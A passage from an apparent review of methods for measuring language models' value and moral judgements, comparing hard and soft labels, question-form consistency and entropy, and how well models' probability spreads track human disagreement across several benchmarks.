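| | A/B under wording 1 | A/B under wording 2 | Average | Marginal entropy | QF-E | 1 − QF-C |
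|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model S | 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model T | 83/17 | 17/83 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Model R has an entropy of 1 bit under each wording, and neither distribution differs from the average. Model S has zero entropy under each wording, but each distribution diverges from the average by 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If a study publishes only the averaged soft labels, the two models have the same labels and get the same score against any reference. However, a user who chose wording 1 would get A every time from Model S but not from Model R.

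Model T shows a problem with cut-offs. Scherrer and colleagues plot each model's QF-E against its inconsistency and divide the plot into regions with lines at a QF-E of 0.7 and a QF-C of 0.6. Model T falls in the region for certain and consistent models, although it favours A five to one under one wording and B five to one under the other. A model's two scores are therefore more informative than its region.

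Neither number distinguishes an undecided model from one that answers at random. Both would have the same position as Model R on the team's plot, in the corner marked for a model making random choices. Refusals can also put a model there, because the team recorded 0.5 for each action when a model gave no valid answer to some form of a scenario. A model that refused every form of a scenario would therefore look completely undecided on it.

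Small samples also make the two parts harder to separate, because chance differences between forms look like inconsistency. With six forms and five replies to each, a model that always chose between two answers with equal probability would appear inconsistent by about 0.14 bits, or about 0.06 bits with ten replies to each form.

### What MoralChoice found

The team tested 28 models on both the low-ambiguity scenarios and the dilemmas. The six question forms are based on three wordings, in which the model must answer "A" or "B", repeat the action it prefers, or answer yes or no when asked whether it prefers one action over the other. The team sampled each form five times for each low-ambiguity scenario and ten times for each dilemma, at a temperature of 1. The models ranged from a Google model with 80 million parameters to the GPT-4 of mid-2023. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the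 results are useful mainly as an illustration of the method.

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave the commonsense action a high probability. The six exceptions were among the smallest models, and their high marginal entropies had different causes. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were fairly certain within each form but changed their answers when the wording or the option order changed. The small Flan-T5 and Bloomz models were consistent across forms but uncertain within them. This second pattern might suggest ambivalence on a dilemma, but it looks more like random answering on items like the one with the pedestrian.

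On the dilemmas, most models had a high marginal entropy, which Scherrer and colleagues expected because the dilemmas are hard to decide. However, most models were on the "certain" side of the QF-E line, and many of those were on the "inconsistent" side of the consistency line. For these models, at least 0.4 bits of average marginal entropy comes from disagreement between question forms, which has little to do with how hard the dilemma is. The yes-or-no wording also made most models less certain than the other wordings did, so even QF-E depends on which forms a researcher includes.

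Seven models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, were more certain of their answers to the dilemmas. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which the team translates as a split of about 80 to 20. A model that was certain on 30% of the dilemmas and evenly split on the other 70% would also average 0.7 bits.

Four of the seven models also tended to make the same choices, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair of the four. All four gave a probability of at least 0.75 to refusing the dying mother's request for help. The team suspects that training on human preferences produced both the decisiveness and the agreement. A confident soft label on a dilemma is not evidence that the dilemma is easy.

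### Unstable answers in newer models

Later work has found that value judgements can also change for reasons other than the wording of the question. Shaw and colleagues put short, morally irrelevant passages before MoralChoice scenarios and began each scenario with "Later". The passages described something pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). On low-ambiguity scenarios, the unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule, by an average of more than 30 percentage points.

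That is the largest effect in the study, but most of it does not come from the unpleasantness, since all three kinds of passage lowered this model's probability of the rule-following action. Llama-3.2-3B seems to have trouble with any extra text. Across the four models tested, the average gap between unpleasant and neutral passages was never much more than ten points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier. Unpleasant passages did not significantly lower its probability of the rule-following action on the dilemmas, and the passages had no significant effect on its verdicts in two other collections of moral questions. The team also tried images on two small models, and the average shifts were under two points.

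Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for two of the model families. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

A distractor adds content, so it isn't strictly a new question form, but a researcher can still treat the versions with and without distractors as forms and compute QF-C over them. This works best with soft labels, because the top option's probability can drop by 30 points and still be the highest, which leaves the hard label unchanged.

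In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude from this kind of instability that a model's values are a distribution rather than a fixed point. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and attribute the variation in the answers to the model's parameters, the prompt and the reasoning. On a task that involved predicting the emoji in a tweet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers across five identical runs on more than half of the queries, even at a temperature of 0.2. This shows that answers to a subjective question can vary a good deal at a low temperature, but not how much these models vary on questions about values.

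### Hard labels from repeated runs and changed wordings

One hard label records no uncertainty, but a collection of them can. Du and colleagues used two sets of value questions. In one, the model reads 40 short portraits of people and rates on a six-point scale how similar it is to each. The other has 1,613 scenarios with two possible actions. The team asked every question ten times and calculated the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once:

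| Model | Portraits | Scenarios (choice of action) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B changed its answer on every portrait and on none of the scenarios. The team suspects the number of options matters, since answers can vary more across six ratings than between two actions. Whatever the reason, calling a model stable or unstable makes little sense without specifying the kind of item.

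Mistral-7B was the most reliable of the four models on repeated questions, but when the team made small changes to the prompts for the portraits, its answers matched the original ones only 20.51% of the time. This is close to the pattern of Model S, and repeating identical runs would not have revealed it, however many there were.

Llama-3-8B had a different weakness. When the team swapped the content of the two options in the scenarios, it chose the same action only 36% of the time. Random answering would match about half the time, so a rate this low suggests a preference for one position, and the model did favour whichever option came second.

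The flip rate is a crude measure. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 will change its answer at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an evenly split model. Keeping the counts is better, since they would typically be nine to one in the first case and close to five each in the second. The counts estimate the soft label, with the sampling error described earlier.

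Greedy decoding removes that sampling error, but it gives the same answer every time under a given form, so QF-E is always 0 and all remaining variation counts as inconsistency. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% under one wording, and 49% and 51% under another, the inconsistency is about 0.0003 bits with soft labels and 1 bit, the maximum, with greedy answers. Hard labels from several wordings can therefore make a nearly undecided model look like one with firm but contradictory views.

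### Adding an option for indecision

A researcher can also let the model answer that it is undecided. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, did this with nine models from 2024 and 2025. Each question describes two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asks which should receive the only available kidney. The team gave each model 14 such pairs 60 times and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

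When the question allowed only the two patients as answers, 17.31% of people's answers differed from the most common choice for the pair. For the eight models in the same comparison, the share of answers that differed from the model's own usual choice ranged from 0.24% for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Despite these low figures, a model's choice could still depend on the order in which the patients were described. When the team reversed the order, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred a different patient in five of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences stayed the same in all of them.

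The team then added "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the pairs, while most models rarely chose it and some never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still much less than people. The team also tried four other wordings: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Indecision remained rare with all of them, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

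These options mean different things. "I need more information" expresses doubt, and "too similar" describes a tie. Somebody might choose the coin with complete conviction, because a lottery seems the fairest way to allocate something that two people need equally. The result of a study that offers only one of these options may therefore not measure the model's rate of indecision.

An undecided option also changes what entropy measures. In a version of the test without the chat history, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose to flip a coin every time on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. Its soft label for those pairs would put all the probability on the coin flip, giving an entropy of 0, the same as for a model that always picks the same patient. A model that picks each patient half the time and never flips the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Studies with an undecided option should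 therefore report its probability separately from the spread over the other options.

Random noise can also look like indecision. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always chose the coin, but many of their replies were gibberish, and the team resampled until it got a clear decision. Even replies with a clear decision often contained gibberish, so this result is very weak evidence of how the models handle a hard choice.

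Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at predicting people's answers, with the coin as an option, from 45% to 66%. None of the models chose the coin before training. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, but more than 60% of those choices were on pairs where the person had made a decision, and the models missed more than 75% of the pairs where the person had not. Some of those misses are unavoidable because each person judged a different set of pairs, so each prediction is compared with only one person's answer. Even a model that correctly estimated how often people in general choose the coin would often mispredict an individual's answer.

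### Recognising ambivalence in others

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, tested whether models can recognise when somebody else is undecided. Their benchmark has 345 long, high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics. Each comes with 11 descriptions of a character's values, which makes 3,795 perspectives. The model is asked whether the character would find an action acceptable, and can answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous".

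In some descriptions the character endorses the reasons on both sides equally, so the right answer is "Ambiguous". In others the character sees both sides but gives priority to one, so the right answer is "Yes" or "No". A model that always answered "Ambiguous" would fail the second kind, which makes it a useful control. The results for five of the ten models were:

| Model | Character equally divided | Character leans to one side |
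|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.45% | 86.34% |
| GPT-4o | 38.37% | 92.73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.28% | 93.91% |
| Mistral-24B | 61.74% | 78.70% |
| Mistral-123B | 63.19% | 84.78% |

Random guessing would score 33% in either column. GPT-4o scores only slightly above that when the character is equally divided, but is very accurate when the character leans to one side. The two Mistral models more often answer "Ambiguous" correctly, but they also give that answer more often when the character does lean to one side. Lee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and it may partly reflect different thresholds for answering "Ambiguous". Phrasing the questions in the first person lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the equally divided characters by 14.78 points.

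The benchmark uses greedy decoding and records one hard label per question. A hard label can capture ambivalence if the options include it, but here the ambivalence is in the character description. A model could get every question right by reading carefully and still never choose "undecided" when answering for itself.

### What a forced choice hides

If an item has no undecided option, neither a hard label nor a soft label can assign probability to being undecided. MoralChoice's prompts told the models not to begin a reply with "I cannot", because some had declined to choose. The resulting distribution describes how a model answers when it has to choose, which may be quite different from how it would answer if it could decline.

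The soft label doesn't necessarily show that anything is missing. In the forced version of the kidney test, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the lighter drinker in all 60 runs on every pair that differed only in drinking. Two of these pairs were presumably among those on which it later chose the coin every time. The two versions are not fully comparable, because the forced version kept the chat history and the version with the coin did not. Still, the results suggest that a model can give an option a probability of 1 when forced to choose and 0 when it can choose the coin instead.

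Forcing a choice also hides indecision in the human response distribution. An even split between two options could come from two camps with firm views, or from a population in which hardly anyone can decide. With an undecided option, the first population might answer (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Without it, both give (0.5, 0.5), so an exact match between a model's distribution and the human one doesn't show whether the model reflects disagreement or indecision.

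## Whether a model's spread of probability follows human disagreement

A model's option distributions follow human disagreement if they are more spread out on items where people disagree more. A small average distance from people's answers doesn't establish this, because a model can achieve it by picking the majority's side on easy items. In the studies so far, the model's spread usually grows too little as human disagreement grows, though the results depend a good deal on the task.

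### Everyday dilemmas

Russo and colleagues used their 1,618 Reddit dilemmas to test whether a model's spread of probability follows human disagreement. They gave each dilemma to a model at a temperature of 1, once for every human judgement they had of it, or about 32 times on average. Each reply gave a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a reason. The share of "acceptable" verdicts is the model's soft label, and the model's score is the absolute difference between that share and the share among people. With two options, this is the total variation distance.

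The models came close to people when at least 90% of the commenters agreed, but the gap widened as consensus fell. Near an even split, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a "council" that drew its answers from all the models. If people split 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means the model answers 84/16. Sampling noise explains little of the gap, since 32 answers from a model with even probabilities would miss an even split by only 0.07 on average. Even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

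Over all dilemmas, the average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for the council. Two simple rules put these figures in perspective. Because the dilemmas cover the range of consensus evenly, the popular side has about 75% support on average, and the rules would score as follows:

| Rule | People split 55/45 | People split 95/5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
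| All probability on the majority's choice | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The GPT models did about as well on average as either rule, and the council did slightly better. The second rule also shows why the gap widens when people disagree. If a model always knew the majority's choice and gave it, the gap would widen even more steeply, so the widening is a sign of one-sided answers and doesn't mean that the models misjudge which side is more popular.

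The team also ran the models at a temperature of 0, where the repeated answers should nearly all be the same and so amount to a hard label. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the average gap for all ten models. The reduction ranged from 0.03 for Qwen 1.5 to 0.12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gap fell from 0.41 to 0.29. The soft labels were closer to people's answers than the near-hard ones, but most of the gap remained.

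The materials may explain some of the remaining difference between models and people. To keep models from recognising the posts, the team had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. The commenters had judged the original posts, which may have contained details missing from the rewrites. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But Dickerson and colleagues found the same pattern outside Reddit, in their kidney-allocation test, where models looked aligned with people in clear cases and diverged sharply in contested ones.

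Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did not improve on the plain GPT models, but giving it values to reason from did. For each answer, the team drew a few values, such as honesty or autonomy, according to how often commenters mentioned them on that topic, and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The 5 is surprisingly low, because sampling noise alone should leave about 7 points with 32 independent answers. Because the variety came from the commenters' own reasons, the result shows that a model can produce a wider spread when a researcher supplies the differences between people, not that it already has that spread.

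### Labelling texts

Wang and Li compared soft and hard labels with the votes of human annotators. The model classified news sentences as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion, and comments as hate speech or not, so it did not have to judge what anyone ought to do in a dilemma. The prompt asked for the probability that each category was appropriate, so the probabilities represent the model's uncertainty about the right label, not a forecast of how people would vote.

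The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' votes, where lower is better. The news data has 3,575 sentences with five votes each, and the hate speech data has 2,235 comments with at least two votes each.

| Task | Model | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 |
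| Hate speech | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The soft label is closer in all six rows. But this alone doesn't show that the models' spread follows human disagreement, because almost any spreading of probability lowers the divergence when annotators often split. Suppose five annotators vote 3–2–0. A hard label for the winner has a divergence of 0.24. Replacing every hard label with 0.70 on the chosen category and 0.15 on each of the others would lower the divergence in this example to 0.12, although the replacement adds no information.

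A better test compares only texts with the same hard label. Among sentences that a model labelled "factual" or "writer's opinion", a higher probability on that label generally went with a larger share of annotators choosing it. This held for all three models, but sentences labelled "mixed" showed no such trend.

Even this could happen without any link to disagreement, if a model were wrong more often when its probabilities were spread out. So Wang and Li also grouped the texts by how concentrated the model's probabilities were and measured annotator agreement within each group. On the news sentences, agreement rose with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but only weakly and unevenly for Qwen. On hate speech, the most concentrated group had the highest agreement for every model, but the groups in between followed no consistent order. The probabilities therefore carry some information about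 disagreement, but how much depends on the model and the task.

The models also differ greatly in how much they spread probability across categories. Luna put at least 0.95 on one category for 88% of the hate speech comments, compared with 52% for Qwen and 6% for Sonnet 5. This probably explains why Luna gained least from soft labels on that task, since its soft labels were already close to hard labels.

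Researchers often label texts to answer a further question, such as whether left-leaning outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones. Wang and Li ran regressions to answer such questions for three tasks (the third sorted reports of protests) and three models, with the model's labels in place of human ones. Soft labels gave the smaller error in only five of the nine cases. When Qwen labelled the news sentences, the error was 16.8 percentage points for soft labels and 12.3 for hard ones.

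They then corrected the labels with a small sample of human judgements. For each text and category, the corrected value is:

corrected value = *g* + (*S*/π)(*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the model's soft or hard label for the category, and *Y* is 1 if the human reference is that category and 0 otherwise. *S* is 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's chance of being in that sample. The corrected value, averaged over all possible samples, equals *Y*, however poor the model's label is. A better label makes the result less noisy because it leaves smaller errors to correct.

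With this correction, soft labels gave lower error than hard labels in all nine cases, by 3.4% to 20.8%. They also gave lower error in all nine cases under a second method, which uses the human sample to estimate how the model's labels relate to human ones, but the reduction was smaller, at 0.6% to 4.1%. In a simulation where the soft label was only a recoded hard label, the second method gave identical errors for both. Its gains on the real texts therefore come from information in the probabilities that the hard label leaves out.

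The human reference in these regressions is a single category for each text (the annotators' most popular choice for the news sentences and comments, and the dataset's event label for the protest reports), so the regressions test how well soft labels help to predict a hard one. The result also suggests that a soft label can be worth keeping even when its numbers describe people's answers poorly.

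Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied classifiers trained to reproduce human annotations of texts. Annotators had marked which moral foundations (such as care, fairness or loyalty) appear in tweets and Reddit posts, and which human values appear in short arguments. The classifiers' uncertainty is therefore about what a text expresses rather than what is right.

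They trained one version of RoBERTa, a small language model, on majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each label. They then correlated the entropy of the classifier's output with the entropy of the annotators' labels:

| Texts | Trained on majority labels | Trained on annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.155 | 0.253 |
| Reddit posts | 0.291 | 0.407 |
| Tweets | 0.505 | 0.535 |

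Training on the shares raised the correlation on all three datasets, though it was still low for the arguments. Each text had only a few annotators, so the human entropy is a noisy measure, which limits how high any correlation could go.

The training also made the classifier, which had been too confident on the Reddit posts, too uncertain about them, including posts where the annotators agreed. More spread is an improvement only on items where annotators disagree. Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text, on each annotator's labels separately, hoping that its sampled answers would reproduce the variety in the labels. On the tweets, the correlation for this version was 0.003, so training on conflicting labels was not enough to reproduce the disagreement.

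Annotators disagreed more about longer arguments. Classifiers trained to match the share of annotators who chose each label were also more uncertain about longer arguments, but those trained on majority labels were less uncertain.

### Greedy decoding and sampling on survey questions

Libovický asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered either with a number alone or with its reasoning first, and either by greedy decoding or by sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The table compares the models' English answers with those of US respondents. "MSD" is the mean squared difference between the average answers, with each scale converted to run from 0 to 1, and "KL" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The last column, which concerns correlations between answers, applies only to sampling.

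| Model | Prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampling | KL, greedy | KL, sampling | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
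| | Reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| | Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Sampling brought the average answer closer to the American one in all eight rows, sometimes by a lot. The mean squared difference between two countries in the study ranges from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). When Mistral reasoned first, its greedy answers were 0.188 from the American average, much further apart than any two of the countries. Its sampled answers were 0.022 away, about as far as one Western country is from another. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same model by changing only the decoding rule.

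The Kullback-Leibler divergence also fell with sampling in seven of the eight rows. It rose only for LLaMA 3 with the number-only prompt, from 1.71 to 2.99. The same rise occurred in German and Czech, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Options that the model never chose may explain it. A greedy answer is a hard label, whose divergence is infinite whenever people disagree, so the finite values in the greedy column must come from some adjustment for zeros or from the reverse form of the divergence. An adjustment that has a larger effect on one answer than on hundreds could make the greedy answers look better than they are.

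These averages compare one way of answering with another. They don't show whether a model spreads its answers more on the questions that divide Americans, which would require a question-by-question comparison. Estimating them also takes many samples. Libovický found that the mean squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples and the Kullback-Leibler divergence only after several hundred, far more than most earlier studies drew.

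### Correlations between answers

A model can match people on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Take an invented pair of yes-or-no questions:

| | Yes to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Model | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The people and the model both split 50/50 on each of the two questions, so any score that takes the questions one at a time is perfect. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.2 for the people and 1 for the model, so two-fifths of the people give a combination of answers that the model never gives.

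Libovický's self-correlation distance summarises how much the correlations between survey questions differ between two groups of respondents. He computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the human respondents. To do the same for a model, he had it answer the whole questionnaire in many separate conversations and treated each conversation as a respondent. The distance between countries ranges from 0.64 to 0.95, and every model in the table is more than 0.95 from the American respondents.

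Mistral with reasoning and sampling has the best score in the table on both item-by-item measures, but its self-correlation distance is 1.62. Its answers are also more strongly correlated overall than those of American respondents, with a score of 2.80 compared with 1.66. Libovický describes such patterns as overly rigid. LLaMA 3 with the number-only prompt, however, scores 0.90, which means its answers are less strongly correlated than people's.

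The set-up may account for part of the rigidity. Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and its later answers may be more consistent with them as a result. Asking each question in a separate conversation would remove that influence, but also any way to link the answers.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. A copula, a statistical model of how variables vary together, beat the best language model by 0.08 to 0.12 on the audit's composite score. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that if simulated respondents were like draws from a population, their answers should vary along about as many independent dimensions as people's do. The low diversity of language models' output is a reason to doubt that they do.

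Researchers cannot detect this problem from hard or soft labels if they store the labels separately for each item. To check for it, they have to keep the complete set of answers from each run.

### Trolley problems and added noise

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each scenario offered two outcomes with different victims. The scenarios varied nine attributes, such as the victims' age, their number and whether they were crossing legally. An attribute's effect is the average change in the chance of being spared when that attribute changes, for instance from old to young.

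Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, computed the same nine effects for four models and measured their Euclidean distance from the human ones. The models' effects were often in the same direction as the human effects but stronger, which he took as a sign of "more uncompromising decisions". However, the human effects are mild partly because they average over people who disagree, so a person who always saves the larger group would also look uncompromising by comparison.

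Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, extended this to 32 open models and also measured the probabilities the models gave to the two choices. People strongly prefer saving more lives but have hardly any preference between swerving and staying on course. Most of the models were about equally confident in both kinds of choice. Confidence varied more between models than between attributes. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, while the Llama models were much less confident. This is fairly direct evidence that the spread of these models' probabilities depends more on the model than on how much people agree.

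The team then added randomness with dropout, a technique developers normally use only in training. While a model was answering, they zeroed a random 5% or 10% of its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. At 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human effects, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. The distance for Llama-3-70B fell from 0.686 to 0.522, the best result of all, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 0.958 to 1.066.

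Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence makes models' decisions more like people's. But a simpler process could also reduce the distance. Suppose that noise flips a share *e* of a model's choices, whatever the scenario. If the model originally spared a character with probability *p*, the new probability is:

*p*′ = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

The effect of age is the difference between two such probabilities, one for young characters and one for old. Subtracting one from the other cancels the *e* at the front and leaves the original difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The same holds for every attribute, so flipping 10% of the choices shrinks all nine effects by a fifth.

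For a model with exaggerated preferences, this looks like an improvement. In an invented case with two attributes, let people's effects be 0.6 and 0.2 and the model's 0.9 and 0.6:

| Choices flipped | Model's effects | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.72, 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0, 0 | 0.63 |

The model learned nothing about people between the first row and the third. In general, if *m*ᵢ are the model's effects and *h*ᵢ the human ones, flipping a small share of the model's choices reduces the distance whenever Σ *m*ᵢ*h*ᵢ is smaller than Σ *m*ᵢ². If the model's preferences are already too weak, flipping moves it further from the human effects. For example, if its effects were 0.3 and 0.1, flipping 10% of its choices would raise the distance from 0.32 to 0.38.

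Noise could therefore explain why dropout helped many models and hurt some. It would also fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that dropout can worsen the match on particular attributes, such as age and species. Shrinking the model's effect worsens the match wherever that effect was already no stronger than people's.

The size of the changes is a further check, because flipping can reduce the distance by at most 2*e* times the combined length of the model's effects, √(Σ *m*ᵢ²). If that length were 1.5, flipping 10% of choices could account for a reduction of up to 0.30. Of the 24 improvements, 18 are smaller than 0.30. The other six, including a drop of 0.51 for Qwen3-1.7B, would require more flips or stronger initial preferences. Dropping 10% of the attention weights isn't the same as flipping 10% of the choices, so the true flip rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

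At first sight, the team's entropy measurements count against this explanation. They use the identity that also underlies the MoralChoice measures, but they average over different things. Scherrer and colleagues average over question forms of one scenario, while Kwon and colleagues average over scenarios:

mutual information = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy within a scenario

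High mutual information here means the model's choice varies between scenarios, as it should if the choice depends on who is in the road. The corresponding measure in MoralChoice is high when rewording a question changes the answer, which is a fault. A model could score high on the first measure and zero on the second.

With dropout, mutual information rose and the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed. Random flipping should instead lower mutual information and raise the entropy within a scenario. For example, a model that is certain in every scenario and picks each case half the time has a mutual information of 1 bit and an entropy within a scenario of 0. After 10% of its choices flip at random, these become 0.53 and 0.47. The measurements are also hard to reconcile with the team's own account, because a model that had become less confident about individual scenarios should have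 a higher entropy within them.

But the rise in mutual information could come from noise. If the team ran each scenario once, with its own random set of dropped weights, the formula would count any resulting change in probability as a difference between scenarios. For example, if a model gives two cases a probability of 0.5 each, and dropout randomly pushes one to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, its mutual information rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, even though the victims make no difference to its choice. Running each scenario many times and averaging the probabilities before calculating mutual information would prevent this.

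The team also asked three people to judge 100 scenarios and compared their average choices with those of Qwen3-1.7B. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. If the two choices count as 0 and 1, answering 0.5 to every scenario would have had an error of at most 0.25. A fairer test would compare dropout with randomly flipping the same model's choices, at whatever rate gives the closest match to people.

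The distance also shrinks as models get larger, without any added noise. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured it for 75 model configurations and found that it falls by about 21% for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models. However, the distance is based on only nine averages over thousands of scenarios, and a model could match all nine while remaining just as certain on the scenarios that divide people most. Checking that would require many people's answers to each scenario, as in the Reddit dilemmas.

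## Arguments for scoring the choice and for scoring the distribution

One argument for scoring how well a model's probabilities match human disagreement is based on the information in soft labels, and another is based on pluralism. Defenders of hard labels point out that users see one answer at a time and that some questions have a right answer.

### A soft label contains more information

1. The researcher computes the hard label from the soft label.
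2. Anything computed from the soft label contains no more information than the soft label itself.
3. Some of the extra information in the soft label concerns the model's values.

A researcher who keeps only the hard label therefore loses something about the model's values.

By the data-processing inequality, a hard label computed from a soft label cannot contain more information than the soft label. Some use of the soft label therefore does at least as well as every use of the hard one, but a particular formula can still do worse. For example, Wang and Li's uncorrected soft labels did no better than hard labels in four of nine regressions.

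The theorem also requires that both labels come from the same output. If the soft label comes from the first token and the hard label comes from the written answer, neither makes the other redundant, because the two can disagree and a written refusal contains information that the letter probabilities lack.

The easiest claim to doubt is that the extra information in a soft label concerns values. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of responses to 5,144 situations, with each pair shown in both orders. The order significantly affected the choice in all 18 model configurations with enough valid answers. Ten favoured the first position and eight the second. The effect was typically small, but the most extreme configurations chose the first option about 39% and 66% of the time. A soft label of 0.55 to 0.45 from a single order could therefore reflect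 only the order of the responses.

Hard labels have the same problem, because changing the order of the options can reverse the label when a model is nearly undecided. This is a good reason to test several forms of each question, but not to discard the probabilities.

### Users meet one answer

1. A test of values should show how a model treats the people who use it.
2. Each of those people gets an answer, not a distribution.
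3. The hard label records that answer.

On this view, the hard label is the thing to score.

A hard label records every user's answer only if the model always gives the same one. If a model samples its answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the hard label leaves out the answer that 40% of users get. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 only changes the split to 69% and 31%. The hard label is accurate for every user only under greedy decoding, and only if they all word the question the same way. If each user's answer matters, it is natural to count answers across users, which produces a soft label.

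A larger problem with both hard and soft labels is that few users ask multiple-choice questions. Samway and colleagues had eleven models answer human-rights scenarios with both a 1-to-5 rating and a paragraph, and the format mattered a good deal. The table shows how far four of the models were from the average rating of four people on 20 scenarios. A positive number means the model supported the restrictions more than the people did.

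| Model | Rating | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 0.1 points in their ratings but by 1.45 points in their paragraphs, so someone choosing between them by the ratings alone would miss nearly all of the difference.

The study's finding that models differed significantly from people only in their paragraphs is weaker than it sounds. Mistral Medium 3 was further from people in its ratings than in its paragraphs, yet only the paragraph difference was significant. The team sampled five paragraphs per scenario, which may have made smaller differences detectable. The four people were all computer science students, and their average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. They wrote no paragraphs, so nobody knows whether they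 would have expressed different views in prose.

Instructions can matter even more than format. When the team told models to defend either individual rights or government authority, the two sets of English paragraphs differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. A company's instructions to its model could therefore outweigh anything measured by a test without those instructions.

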